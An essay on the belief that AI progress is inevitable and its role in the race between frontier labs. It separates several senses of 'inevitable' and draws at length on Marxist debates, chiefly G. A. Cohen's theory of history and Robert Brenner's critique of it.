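# The belief that AI progress is inevitable, and its effect on the race to build it

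## What it means to call AI progress inevitable

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to need human thought, such as writing programs, proving theorems or holding a conversation. Its abilities have grown quickly since about 2020, and many of the people who build, fund, regulate or oppose it believe that nobody can stop its progress. They often say, "If we don't build it, someone else will." An inevitability claim is a claim that some AI development will happen whatever particular people, firms or governments choose. An inevitability narrative is a public story that is based on such a claim and serves to justify a course of action.

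People tend to call AI progress inevitable when somebody proposes to limit AI. At the US Senate's Oversight of AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, William Dally, a senior vice president of the chipmaker Nvidia, testified that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle." *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of those hearings, finds that industry witnesses frequently described AI's development as unavoidable, and that Senator Richard Blumenthal adopted the idea and used it to argue that attempts to pause or curb AI were unfeasible.

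Much of the argument concerns the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They work under race dynamics, the pressure on rival developers to move faster or take less care because each fears falling behind. Two proposals for easing that pressure are easy to confuse. A pause, which an open letter called for in 2023, is a temporary halt to training more capable models. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without halting development. Anthropic's chief executive called for pacing in September 2026, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) states that pacing does not mean halting model training.

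Within days Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said the US could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its competitive edge to China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, relayed the remark from Reuters for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Johnson was rejecting a pause, which Amodei had not asked for. But the worry about China also applies to pacing, and Leavy (2026) raised it against Amodei's plan in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei shares some of the worry, and his essay warns that not building the technology may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

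### Five claims that share a word

People who call AI progress inevitable may mean any of at least five things. From weak to strong, they run roughly like this:

1. Someone will build a given capability eventually.
2. Someone will build it by a certain date.
3. It will take a particular form, for instance systems that a few private companies own and that replace most human labour.
4. No policy could delay it.
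5. If one actor abstains, that changes nothing.

The claim that someone will eventually build a technology is a weak one. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, an essay against the belief that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is bound to come, points out that "inevitable" covers the whole future of humanity, and almost anything will happen in that much time. Borretti suggests attaching a number of years, so that a capability is "5-inevitable" or "10-inevitable", which makes the claim specific enough to dispute. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace much of the disagreement between believers in transformative AI and sceptics to differences over the time frame of predictions and the path each side assumes technology will follow. Two people looking at the same systems can disagree about inevitability because one is thinking about the next decade and the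 other about the next few centuries.

The list is only roughly ordered. A claim about the form of AI doesn't contain a claim about its date, and the claim about abstention is in one respect the narrowest of the five, since it concerns a single actor. It belongs at the strong end because of the word "nothing". A company that stays out might not change when AI arrives but could still affect how safe the first systems are, or who owns them. Someone can also consistently think that one company's abstention would achieve little and that a treaty between governments would achieve a lot. An engineer who moves from "my firm can't stop this" to "nobody can stop this" has added a claim about policy and needs separate evidence for it.

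The everyday sentence "if we don't build it, someone else will" is ambiguous. Someone who says it may mean that abstaining makes no difference, so nobody should feel guilty about taking part. Amodei's remark about authoritarian powers needs almost the opposite premise, that abstaining would not prevent the technology but would greatly affect who controls it. People often conflate the two ideas, though they can't both be right about the same case.

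### From a prediction to a recommendation

People often take the claim that AI progress is inevitable as a reason not to resist it, or as a reason to speed it up. Neither conclusion follows from the prediction alone. Borretti compares the second to reasoning that, since one will die someday, one might as well die today.

Even if it were certain that somebody will build a given system by 2035, concluding that nobody should resist requires a further assumption, that resistance is worthless unless it prevents the system altogether. But resisters may want the system in 2034 instead of 2029, or in a safer form, or may just not want to have taken part. Whether those aims justify resisting is a value judgement. The economic writer Michael Rothschild, quoted in *Shared (Mis)Understandings*, makes the same assumption when he dismisses being for or against a natural phenomenon as "a waste of time and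 mental energy". By contrast, MacIntyre's *Prediction and Politics* (1963), a guide to the word "inevitable" for fellow socialists, opens with a reader's complaint about the habit of "regarding economic inevitables as unworthy targets for opposition".

The advice to speed up needs a different premise, either that sooner is better than later or that it matters a great deal who gets there first. Amodei argues for something like the first. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he believes each year of delay means deaths that AI could have prevented. Yet in the same essay he argues for going slower, because he weighs those deaths against the risks of losing control of AI. His conclusion depends on how he weighs the two, since the prediction that AI is coming underlies both.

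People who believe AI progress is inevitable respond to that belief in different ways. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), those who fear that AI will destroy humanity, those who want to accelerate it and some of its academic critics all present its path as already set. The first group asks for centralised control, the accelerationists reject regulation, and the critics regard reform as futile. Socialists who thought their revolution inevitable split in a similar way. MacIntyre describes German social democrats before 1914 who thought the certainty of a socialist future justified mere routine in the present. The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov thought certainty could instead spur people to act. In *On the Role of the Individual in History* (1898), he cited the English Puritans, who were fatalists but had more energy than any rival party. He allowed that some opponents of an event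 may slacken once they think it inevitable, but added that others fight on with "the vigour of despair".

### What inevitability is not

In *Inevitability in History*, the philosopher Monroe Beardsley (1971) worked out what historians can sensibly mean by "inevitable". On his account, one event made a later event inevitable if both happened and, because of the earlier one, nothing that opponents of the later one could then do would have prevented it. His example was the Tet offensive of early 1968, a surprise attack by communist forces on the cities of South Vietnam, which a historian might say made the start of American troop withdrawals inevitable.

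The reference to opponents is essential. The historian means that the people who wanted the war to go on had no move that would have worked. The withdrawal still depended on other people to want the troops home, give the orders and arrange the transport. An accident could also have prevented it. Beardsley imagines one with nerve gas that left the United States uninhabitable, in which case the soldiers would have been better off in Vietnam. The historian's claim is still a strong one, and a single well-supported case of a move that would have worked is enough to refute it. Beardsley also noticed that people often ignore extreme or illegal measures without saying so, which makes history look more inevitable than it was. Something similar probably happens with AI, when people say "no policy could delay it" but mean "no policy that I expect a government to adopt could delay it".

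With that definition in hand, it is easier to keep inevitability apart from four other ideas.

Calling AI progress inevitable can mean that it is very likely. A forecaster might give a capability a 95% chance of arriving by 2030 because nobody is trying hard to stop it. In that case, the estimate isn't evidence of what would happen if somebody tried.

Calling AI progress inevitable can mean that it is irreversible, as in Dally's image of the genie. He supported the image by saying that AI algorithms are widely published and available to all. Nobody can unpublish the existing algorithms, but the next advance at the frontier costs hundreds of billions of dollars by Borretti's estimate, and nobody has to spend that money just because the last advance was published.

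Determinism is the view that every event has causes that ensure it will happen. Beardsley was willing to assume this, but argued that inevitable events would still differ from avoidable ones. If a government's ban prevents something, determinism implies that the ban had causes, but the ban still prevented it. Technological determinism is the separate, narrower view that technology develops by its own logic and largely determines the shape of society. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) also describes a weaker version, in which society influences technology too, but technical momentum has the greater influence. Against both versions, Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door. People decide to open the door when they invent something, and they decide again whether to walk through it.

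**Fatalism** about an event, as used here, is the belief that it will come whatever anyone does. Machan, in *Is Agent Causality Spooky?*, prints a modern formula for how this differs from determinism: "Fatalism is determinism with you left out." The ancient "Idle Argument" shows where fatalism goes wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, you are fated either to recover from your illness or not to. If you are fated to recover, you will do so whether or not you see a doctor, and if you are fated not to, the doctor won't help, so there is no point in seeing one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that you may be fated to recover *because* you see the doctor.

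Philosophers don't all use "fatalism" this way. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, lists several senses of the word and finds one of them, that human action has no influence, barely coherent. The Blog of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019) rejects that sense as a definition because human action obviously has effects (people must marry before they can divorce, for example). The post also says that fatalism differs from determinism in that it makes no reference to causes. These are good objections to fatalism about everything, but fatalism about one particular event can still be true.

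### Conditional inevitability

An outcome is conditionally inevitable when it is certain only because people can be expected to choose in a certain way. G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who defended Marx's theory of history, described this kind of inevitability in a footnote quoted in Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022). He wrote that so far as the socialist revolution is inevitable, it is so "because of what men, being rational, are bound to do", and not in spite of what they do. The socialist publication Left Voice quotes the same passage and calls Cohen's view fatalist. His view isn't fatalist in the sense used here, because on his account the revolution would not come if people chose differently.

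Most serious claims that AI progress is inevitable are conditional in this way. Models exist because investors expect profits and governments fear rivals, and these claims assume that both will keep acting on those motives. Even the grander claims tend to be conditional when read closely. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) criticises a 2024 essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for presenting the passage from melted sand to computer chips to AI as a natural unfolding instead of a series of choices. That fairly describes the essay's tone, but in the sentence the paper singles out, Altman describes the path ahead as "paved with compute, energy, and human will", so progress still depends on people not withholding their will.

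A certainty that rests on expected choices is weaker than one about the motion of planets, because people can change their choices once they see the pattern. MacIntyre's example was pig farming in Britain between the wars. When few farmers kept pigs, pork was expensive and feed was cheap, so many smallholders took up pigs at once. Pork prices then fell and feed became expensive, so they gave up at about the same time, and the cycle started again. An economist who knew the size of the market could predict the gluts, but only until the farmers understood the pattern themselves and could stop following it.

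MacIntyre thought that understanding a process does not always enable people to change it. They may see what they are caught in but have no alternative, or none that enough of them prefer. He also thought that some processes can't be altered much once they have begun, however well the participants understand them. For example, an industrial revolution that starts from peasant labour will produce a corresponding class structure, whatever individuals want. The leaders of the frontier AI labs already describe their race in public, so ignorance of the pattern is not what keeps it going. If anything does hold them in the race, it must be that they lack acceptable alternatives, for example because they have no assurance that rivals would slow down too.

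### An eclipse, an army and the telephone

An eclipse of the moon will come whatever anyone does. Critics thought it inconsistent of Marxists to organise for a revolution they called inevitable, since nobody would found a party to bring about an eclipse. Plekhanov replied that human action is among the conditions that produce a revolution, but not among those that produce an eclipse. Fatalism about eclipses is therefore correct, and astronomers can also predict their date and form. MacIntyre adds that even these predictions hold only if nothing interferes with the system, though with eclipses we can be certain that nothing will.

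The victory of a much stronger army may well be inevitable in Beardsley's sense, if nothing the weaker side can do will prevent it, but the stronger side still has to fight. Any one of its soldiers can be replaced, and perhaps any one division, since, as Beardsley remarks, if one division balked the generals might be bound to find another. The government that sends them is harder to replace. Beardsley's own example, Vietnam, is a warning against assuming that the stronger side will keep fighting, because the side with far greater firepower went home. Anyone who compares AI with an unstoppable army should say whose decision to continue they are assuming.

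The telephone comes closest to what people usually mean by an inevitable invention. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and for Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office. If Bell had given up, somebody else would almost certainly have produced one within a few years. This supports the claim that someone would eventually have built it, and it makes Bell look replaceable. It does not show that nothing would have changed if he had quit, since the patent went to Bell and the company built on it dominated American telephony for about a century. It also does not show that no policy could have delayed the invention, because a race between two inventors is not evidence of what a determined government could have done. The German writer Oswald Spengler went much further, claiming that certain discoveries, including oxygen and Neptune, were destined to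 happen exactly when they did. Beardsley did not see "the slightest plausibility" in the theory behind this claim.

### Why a Marxist debate helps

Socialists argued about inevitability long before AI companies did. MacIntyre noted the irony that they began by telling working people that the existing order was not inevitable, and too often ended by declaring that its overthrow was. The dispute centred on historical materialism, Marx's theory that the way a society produces goods explains its institutions and how they change.

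The debate is useful now mainly because Cohen and his critics separated the theory's claims. Wolff (2011), in *Gerald Allan Cohen*, sets out the two core theses of Cohen's version. The development thesis is that productive forces (what is used to produce things, including tools, materials, skills and technical knowledge) tend to develop throughout history. The primacy thesis is that their level of development explains the relations of production, meaning who controls those forces and other people's labour, and, through those relations, the rest of society. Wolff says that together they amount to a form of technological determinism. But a person can accept that technology tends to advance and still deny that it determines who owns it. Similarly, a person can believe that someone will eventually build advanced AI without believing that it must take a particular form.

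The philosopher Joshua Cohen, in a review of the theory of G. A. Cohen (no relation), divided it into four theses. Two concern growing productive power and the social arrangements that rise or fall with it. The other two are that material hardship will eventually end and that social hardship will end with it. Someone who believed only that productive power grows would not yet have a reason to welcome the result. In *Rationality and Class Struggle* (1980), Levine and Wright argued, in Wolff's summary, that G. A. Cohen had made too little of problems of collective action. Even when people each have good reason to want a change, they may fail to act together to bring it about.

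## Marx and G. A. Cohen on productive forces as the driver of history

Marx's fullest general statement of his theory of history takes up little more than a page of the January 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*. He called it the "guiding principle" of his studies, and Marxists have argued about it ever since. The most rigorous defence of it is G. A. Cohen's *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978, expanded in 2000), which reconstructs Marx's sketch as an argument with separate premises that a critic can check one at a time.

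### The argument of the 1859 Preface

Marx begins with the fact that people have to produce what they live on. In doing so they enter into "definite relations, which are independent of their will", which he calls relations of production. A child born to serfs in medieval France, for example, had to farm under a lord without having chosen that arrangement. Marx holds that the relations of production are "appropriate to a given stage" in the growth of the productive forces.

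Cohen's essay reprinted in *Analytical Marxism* (Roemer, 1986) explains productive forces and relations of production in more detail than Marx had. Technical knowledge has the most room to grow of all the productive forces, so in later periods their growth is largely the growth of useful science. Cohen distinguishes relations of production by how much effective power producers have over their own labour and over the means of production (tools, machinery, raw materials and premises). A slave has no power over either, a serf has some power over both, and a wage worker has full power over their own labour but none over the means of production they use.

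The relations of production make up the economic structure of a society. A "legal and political superstructure", meaning at least the law and the state, arises on that structure, and certain ways of thinking go with it. Factories and machines are not part of the economic structure, though many readers of Marx have included them. In Cohen's reading they lie underneath it, like the ground under a building's foundations. Productive forces such as these must be separate from the economic structure for it to make sense to ask whether either explains the other.

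For a time the relations of production help the productive forces grow. At a certain stage the two come into conflict, and relations that were "forms of development" of the forces turn into "their fetters". An era of social revolution then begins. The economic structure changes, and the superstructure follows sooner or later.

Marx adds that no social order disappears until it has developed all the productive forces it has room for, and that no higher order replaces it until the material conditions for the new one have matured inside the old. He lists the Asiatic, ancient, feudal and modern bourgeois modes of production as successive epochs, and he expects the bourgeois one to be the last that sets classes against each other.

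In the Preface, Marx assumes that the productive forces grow but doesn't say why. He also never mentions class struggle by name, though he and Friedrich Engels had opened the main text of *The Communist Manifesto* with it eleven years earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Marx* (2003) suggests that he may have had the police censor in mind.

### The orthodoxy of the Second International

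Socialist and labour parties formed an international federation, the Second International, in 1889. Left Voice names Karl Kautsky, Jules Guesde and Georgi Plekhanov among the leaders who defended the view that growing productive forces drive history. Marx's Preface suited them because its sentences are short and sweeping. Levine and Wright think this style also did harm, because a theory that Marx had barely sketched became a dogma that nobody felt free to clarify or correct.

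If a social order has to exhaust its possibilities before it can fall, socialism should come first in the most advanced capitalist countries, and trying to build it anywhere else is folly. According to Levine and Wright, even the Bolsheviks believed this. They took power in backward Russia in 1917 hoping to set off revolutions further west, but those revolutions failed. The Soviet government then pursued industrial growth, causing terrible suffering. Many Western Marxists came to associate the Preface with that policy and quietly dropped it.

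It was therefore a surprise when Cohen, a philosopher trained in the analytic tradition, defended the old orthodoxy in 1978. Roberts, in *Analytical Marxism – an ex-paradigm?*, describes Cohen's book as a defence of "(something like)" that orthodoxy, argued by the standards of the philosophers who had dismissed it.

### The development thesis

When Cohen says that productive forces tend to develop, he means that they tend to become more powerful, which he measures by how little labour the producers need to meet their own unavoidable physical needs. Suppose a farming household has 300 working days in a year and needs 270 of them to keep itself alive and fit for work, leaving a surplus of 30 days. If a better plough cuts the 270 to 200, the surplus rises to 100 days, whether the household spends them on weaving, rest or labour for a landlord.

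The argument for the thesis has three premises about human beings and their situation:

1. People are somewhat rational. When they know how to satisfy a strong want, they are disposed to use the means of satisfying it.
2. People live in scarcity. Nature gives them little of what they want without effort, so they must spend much of their lives on work they would rather not do.
3. People are intelligent enough to find ways of improving their situation.

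Human scarcity, intelligence and rationality together tend to make productive power grow. Scarcity gives people a standing reason to want anything that yields more for the same work, or the same for less. People are intelligent enough that someone occasionally finds such a thing, and rational enough that those who see it works tend to adopt it and rarely go back.

The argument needs all three premises. A beaver lives in scarcity and works hard, but it can't invent a better dam. People who had everything they wanted could invent better tools but would have little reason to. The conclusion is also weaker than it may first appear. *Classical Historical Materialism* (2008), a set of sociology lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin, stresses that the argument holds even if people don't constantly want new technology, as long as they eventually adopt improvements that turn up, however slowly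 and haphazardly, and keep them unless they lose the knowledge.

None of the premises mentions lords, employers, markets or profit, and G. A. Cohen needs to leave them out. If the wish for profit were the basic reason technology improves, capitalism would explain the growth of the productive forces, and the forces could hardly be more fundamental than capitalism. Joshua Cohen, in *Minimalist Historical Materialism*, calls the forces' tendency to grow "autonomous" because social arrangements neither account for it nor permanently block it. G. A. Cohen knew that the argument has a gap, since a society does not always do what would be rational for a single person in its place, and his critics have emphasized this gap.

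### The primacy thesis

In one statement of the primacy thesis, which Levine and Wright quote, Cohen says that the productive forces explain the relations of production "to a far greater extent than vice versa". He therefore allows that the relations also influence the forces, though much less.

Cohen first argues that a given level of technology is compatible with only some relations of production. For example, he thinks slavery is incompatible with a society that runs on computers, because workers educated enough to operate the machines could also revolt successfully. But he saw that this can't establish the primacy of the productive forces: "If high technology rules out slavery, then slavery rules out high technology." A society with this mismatch could in principle remove it by giving up the computers.

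Cohen needs the development thesis to explain why the relations of production give way when they no longer fit the productive forces. People tend to acquire more productive power and don't willingly give up what they have. Cohen also holds that the new relations will be the ones that best suit further growth of the forces. Without this claim, the level of technology might explain why the old order fell, but not why any particular order replaced it.

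Levine and Wright set out the correspondences that Cohen proposes between the size of the surplus and the form of society:

| Surplus | Form of society | Cohen's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | No classes | A ruling class would have nothing to live on |
| Some | Class society before capitalism, such as slavery or serfdom | Rulers can live on what they take from producers, but there is too little for regular investment |
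| Moderately high | Capitalism | There is enough to keep investing in new techniques, and competition forces owners to do it |
| Massive | No classes | Further growth no longer demands sacrifices that producers would refuse to impose on themselves |

The table is coarse. It covers two past transitions and a third that Marx predicted, and it does not rank slavery against serfdom. The third column also reflects Cohen's harsh view that producers left to themselves would not have made the sacrifices that industry required, so exploitation was for a long period a condition of progress.

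### Functional explanation

Marx and Engels wrote in the *Manifesto* that the bourgeoisie cannot exist without constantly revolutionising the instruments of production. If capitalism makes technology grow, the relations of production seem to have priority, and it is hard to see how the level of technology could explain capitalism. Cohen agrees that capitalism makes technology grow, and argues that this is why capitalism exists when it does.

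That is a functional explanation, which explains something by what it tends to cause. Biologists often use such explanations, for example when they say that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones make flight easier. Stated this briefly, the explanation seems to run backwards in time, and Cohen agrees that an event can't be explained by its own later effects. Saying that birds have hollow bones because those bones made flight easier in the past doesn't help, since the bones had to exist before they could cause anything.

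Cohen proposes instead that hollow bones arose because they *would* make flight easier. That fact was already true of birds' ancestors when their bones were still heavy, so the cause came before the effect, as it normally does.

In the essay that Roemer reprinted, Cohen applies this to history in two steps and a conclusion:

1. The level of productive power determines which relations of production would raise productive power further.
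2. Relations that would raise productive power come about, and last, because they would do so.
3. Therefore the level of productive power explains which relations a society has.

The second step alone would not give the forces primacy because, as Cohen points out, it leaves open what determines *which* relations would raise productive power. If the dominant ideology determined this, ideology would have primacy instead. The explanation leads back to the productive forces only with the first step.

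Cohen also illustrates the idea with what he calls a "somewhat naive story," reprinted in Jacobin. The members of a poor and equal community find that treadmills on the river bank would bring more water to their fields. They all want the water, but nobody wants to tread, so they choose treaders by lot. The job is so unpleasant that the treaders need strict supervision, and plenty of people volunteer to be supervisors. The society of equals has become one of supervisors, farmers and treaders. These new relations affect the productive forces by making the irrigation possible, but they came about because the irrigation required them.

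Cohen treats law the same way. A factory owner can keep other people out of the factory because the law is on the owner's side, so legal rights seem to create economic power, yet on Marx's account the economy is supposed to explain the law. Cohen accepts that the rights create the power, but adds that the society has those rights because they sustain that kind of economy. *Classical Historical Materialism* illustrates this with Cohen's image of a roof resting on four struts that would fall over without it. Explaining the roof by its effect of steadying the struts doesn't imply that the roof is unimportant.

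Explanations of this kind are easy to abuse, because showing that something is useful is only the first step in showing that its usefulness explains why it exists. Rain is good for flowers, but that isn't why it rains. Cohen complained that many Marxists make this mistake about the state. They find a way that welfare spending or trade union rights might help capitalism, and conclude without further argument that this is why governments provide them.

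A functional explanation also seems to need a mechanism, which for hollow bones is natural selection. Cohen calls an account of the mechanism an "elaboration", and he argues that we can be justified in accepting a functional explanation before we have an elaboration of it. Naturalists before Darwin could see that animals' bodies fit their surroundings too well for coincidence, and they were right to think that hollow bones had something to do with flight. The argument is fair in biology, but it depends on overwhelming evidence of fit. The evidence in history is thinner, and Cohen admitted that neither he nor anyone else had a good account of how the productive forces bring about the relations that suit them.

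### What it means for relations to fetter the forces

If relations of production last because they promote the growth of the productive forces, they should fall when they stop promoting it. But Marx's word "fetters" has several possible meanings, and the theory's predictions depend on which one is chosen. Cohen returned to the problem in the 1980s and required the right reading to make it plausible both that class societies will eventually fetter their productive forces and that people will overthrow relations that do so.

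Cohen rejected the simplest reading, absolute stagnation, in which productive power stops growing. Stagnation would give people a strong motive to change things, but there is little reason to expect every class society to stagnate, least of all capitalism, which has an extraordinary record of technical change.

On a relative reading, the relations of production fetter the productive forces if productive power grows more slowly than it would under some other feasible arrangement. This is much more likely to happen, but it is harder to explain why it would lead to revolution, because revolutions are dangerous and few people would risk one to raise the growth rate from two per cent to three.

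Cohen then turned from the growth of productive power to its use. An economy may be very good at inventing machines but bad at using them. He argued that under capitalism, new equipment puts people out of work and makes the remaining jobs duller, when under other arrangements it could give everybody shorter hours and more education. People can feel this waste directly, which makes it a more believable cause of revolt.

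However, a system that develops the productive forces faster may use them less well. If two systems both start with productive power of 100, the first might reach 200 after a generation but put only 60 per cent of it to good use, which gives 120. The second might reach only 150 but use 90 per cent, which gives 135, so people get more out of the system that grew more slowly. G. A. Cohen's eventual proposal takes both growth and use into account. As Joshua Cohen reports it, relations fetter the forces when "the trajectory of output levels is less high than it could be", with output understood as something closer to the standard of living than to gross national product.

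Cohen's revised reading is easier to believe than absolute stagnation, but it is further from Marx. Marx held that no social order disappears before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for, so an order whose technology is still advancing should be safe. Under Cohen's revision, such an order might still disappear.

### From guild workshop to factory

The passage from feudal craft production to capitalist manufacture shows how the parts of the theory fit together.

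In a late medieval European town, a master craftsman typically worked with hand tools in a small shop, helped by a few journeymen and apprentices. The tools and the workers' skills were the productive forces. The master controlled the shop and the apprentice was bound to him for years, while in the countryside many peasants owed labour to a lord and could not freely leave. These were the relations of production. The guild statutes, town courts and law of serfdom that upheld them were part of the superstructure. Because the work depended on hand tools and skills that took years to learn, a small shop that trained its own successors was a reasonable way to organise it.

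The productive forces kept growing. In 1776 Adam Smith described a pin workshop in which ten men divided the work and made about 48,000 pins a day. By his estimate, an untrained man working alone could not have made twenty. Many guilds limited how many people a master could employ, and a master with three helpers can't divide a job among ten people, so the rule had become a fetter on the productive forces. It was a fetter even if guild production was still growing, as long as that production fell well short of what people could now achieve by other means.

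Large workshops also needed workers, and Marx called the workers capitalism requires "doubly free". They are free to work for any employer, since no lord can hold them on an estate, and "free" of any other way to make a living, since they have no land or workshop of their own. Serfdom blocked the first kind of freedom and peasant landholding the second.

Cohen describes two ways the advantages of size could lead to larger workshops. Some employers expanded because they saw that doing so would let them produce more cheaply. Others may have expanded for reasons unrelated to efficiency, but the large firms survived while their smaller rivals failed. In both cases, factory production spreads *because* it is more productive.

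The law then changed, despite resistance. French revolutionaries abolished the guilds in 1791, Prussia began to dismantle serfdom in 1807, and the British Parliament repealed the apprenticeship rules of an Elizabethan statute in 1814. Guild masters and landlords had good reason to oppose these changes. Cohen expects obsolete relations of production to last for a while, because the class that benefits from them still holds power and wants to keep it.

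According to Cohen, capitalist relations prevailed in Western Europe because, given the techniques people already had, wage labour in large workshops would raise productive power faster than guilds and serfdom could. That was true before most of the factories existed, so it can help to explain them.

The example works best for firms, since an inefficient workshop goes bankrupt. The mechanism is much less clear for countries, which can keep inefficient property laws for centuries. The order of events is also disputed. The historian Robert Brenner argues in the same volume that property relations had to change before sustained growth could begin.

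### What Cohen does not claim

Cohen's development thesis describes a tendency, so it does not require every society to progress. He discusses the decline of the Roman Empire as an apparent exception that is consistent with the general claim. *Classical Historical Materialism* illustrates the theory by imagining history rerun a thousand times from 100,000 years ago. According to the theory, class societies would appear in every run, and capitalism would sooner or later establish itself somewhere and then spread. The dates could vary enormously, and many societies would stagnate or collapse along the way. One stagnant kingdom therefore does not refute the theory, but a great many that lasted for very long periods without a revolution would be a real problem for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the historical record as "patchy at best".

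Cohen does not deny free will either. He thinks that people bring about these changes by acting on their reasons, and the productive forces consist largely of what people know. Jacobin adds that a cause need not make its effect inevitable. The claim that economic relations shape a country's laws may only mean that they make some laws much more probable than others. Economists likewise predict that people will buy less of something when its price rises, without denying that shoppers choose freely.

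The theory also doesn't try to explain much of social life. In later essays, Cohen distinguished an inclusive version, meant to explain as much of culture and politics as possible in material terms, from a restricted version, which he preferred. The restricted version covers religion, art and ideas only to the extent that they matter to the economy. It implies that people will come to think of themselves in a new way if productive growth requires it, but it gives no reason to expect one creed over another when both are equally compatible with growth.

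Cohen also thinks that determination is not enough for a revolution to succeed. He wrote in 1978 that premature attempts at socialism would end in "a restoration of capitalist society". After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, he presented its fate as confirmation of historical materialism, though this was painful for him as a socialist. His prediction was successful, but it is only modest evidence for the theory, because many people who rejected Marx had also expected Soviet socialism to fail, for different reasons.

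Finally, Cohen accepted that class struggle may always be necessary for one form of society to replace another, and he quoted a letter in which Marx and Engels called it the "immediate driving power of history". He drew attention to the word "immediate". Struggle brings about the change, but the state of the productive forces explains why one class and not another wins in the long run. The theory is about that long-run outcome, so strategy and luck can still decide individual struggles. But this doesn't explain how a mismatch between technology and property turns into a movement that can win. Cohen asked two questions about this that he could not answer to his own satisfaction: "What activates the prospective new class? What ensures its victory?"

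## Why critics reject the primacy of productive forces

Cohen argues from modest facts about individuals to a claim about all of history. Few of his critics deny the facts, but most object to the steps in between. Levine and Wright made those steps easier to inspect by sorting the argument into five theses: (1) a given level of technology is compatible with only some relations of production; (2) technology tends to grow; (3) it therefore outgrows the relations it developed under; (4) when that happens, the relations change; and (5) the new relations are the ones that best suit further growth. If technology has no general tendency to grow, most of the other theses fail too.

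### Reasons not to innovate

The development thesis assumes that people who live in scarcity want to produce more with less work. Levine and Wright ask whose scarcity drove growth in medieval Europe. They doubt that peasants improved their tools for lack of leisure, since there were at times nearly as many holy days as working days. Feudal lords, however, were always short of revenue, because they fought one another for territory and needed soldiers and equipment. Most peasants would probably have given up slow technical progress to be rid of the lords. If so, farming improved mainly because feudal relations gave lords a military need for income and the power to extract it from others. Cohen can't accept this account, because his argument requires a source of growth that doesn't depend on the relations of production.

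In his essay in the collection edited by Roemer, Brenner argues that both main classes of feudal society had good reasons not to innovate. Peasants held their own land and tools, so they could feed themselves without buying or selling much. A family that grew only flax might earn more in most years but might starve when grain was scarce. Growing a little of everything and selling the surplus was safer. Peasants also wanted many children to support them in old age and divided the land among those children, so farms became smaller.

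The lords lived on what they could take from these peasants by force. A lord who bought better equipment had to rely on serfs who gained nothing by using it carefully, and he couldn't dismiss them, because they had their own land to live on. Supervising them closely was expensive. Demanding higher dues or seizing land from another lord was usually more profitable, and both required soldiers. Feudal lords therefore competed hard and invested heavily in the means of coercion rather than production.

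Tenants who have no secure land of their own have to buy what they need, so they have to sell something at a price that others can't undercut. If a neighbour finds a cheaper way to grow wheat, they must copy it or risk losing the farm. Brenner argues that this constant pressure to cut costs, rather than any particular invention, distinguishes modern growth. On this view, capitalism could have begun, and could have raised output enormously, using only techniques that feudal Europe already had. Brenner adds that a plague or an earthquake that happened to produce capitalist property relations would then have as good a claim to "primacy" as a new machine.

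Cohen answered objections of this kind in a 1988 paper with the philosopher Will Kymlicka. Their answer depends on a distinction that the sociologist Vivek Chibber explains in *What Is Living and What Is Dead in the Marxist Theory* (2011). The productive forces have an autonomous tendency to develop, but their actual development depends on the relations of production, which determine whether people benefit from improving their techniques. People will eventually discard relations that hold their techniques back, because they want less toil, and that desire doesn't depend on any particular society. On this view, the manor did stagnate as Brenner describes, but only temporarily.

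This reply answers the objection that Cohen ignored incentives, but it relies on much more human rationality. A peasant can copy a neighbour's plough after seeing that it works better, but one who would be better off under a different property system can't adopt it alone, and may never have heard of it. Chibber makes both points, and adds that any system, once established, gives some people an interest in defending it for reasons unrelated to productivity. Tarrit (2013), in *La transition du féodalisme au capitalisme interprétée par le marxisme analytique*, thinks the two accounts can be combined, but notes that Brenner attributes rationality to individuals, while Cohen attributes it more to humanity. Individuals make the decisions, so Cohen still has to explain how their separate choices add up to the one that humanity would make.

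Brenner's case also has a gap, which he acknowledges. If a lord had a technique so productive that he could pay peasants more than they earned on their own plots and still make a profit, he could attract careful workers without coercing them. Brenner credits this point to Cohen and the political theorist Jon Elster. He thinks such techniques were unlikely to arise under feudalism, but leaves open whether small improvements could eventually have added up to sustained growth.

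### England, France and eastern Europe

Brenner's historical evidence comes from comparing regions that experienced similar shocks. The Black Death reached most of Europe in the late 1340s and killed at least a third of the population in many places, leaving workers scarce and land plentiful. English peasants eventually gained better terms. *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe* points out that landlords in Poland, Brandenburg, Pomerania and East Prussia instead responded to the shortage by imposing serfdom on some of the freest peasants in Europe. Trade had no uniform effect either, since foreign demand for grain encouraged eastern lords to tighten their control.

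England and France diverged later. Serfdom had largely disappeared from both by 1500, but French peasants had won strong rights to their land, while English landlords had kept control of much of theirs. Both populations then grew again.

| Region | Result of the struggle between lords and peasants | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | Lords bound peasants to their estates | Lords met foreign demand for grain with forced labour |
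| France | Peasants were free and held much of the land securely | Families divided their farms, productivity fell and food crises returned |
| England | Peasants were free, but landlords controlled much of the land | Landlords let large farms to tenants who hired labourers, and productivity rose |

By the end of the seventeenth century, England's population had returned to its level of four hundred years earlier, and this time no collapse followed. In Chibber's summary of Brenner's explanation, English lords were too weak to restore serfdom but strong enough to stop peasants from taking over the land. Lords and peasants were both defending what they had, and capitalist farming was the unintended result.

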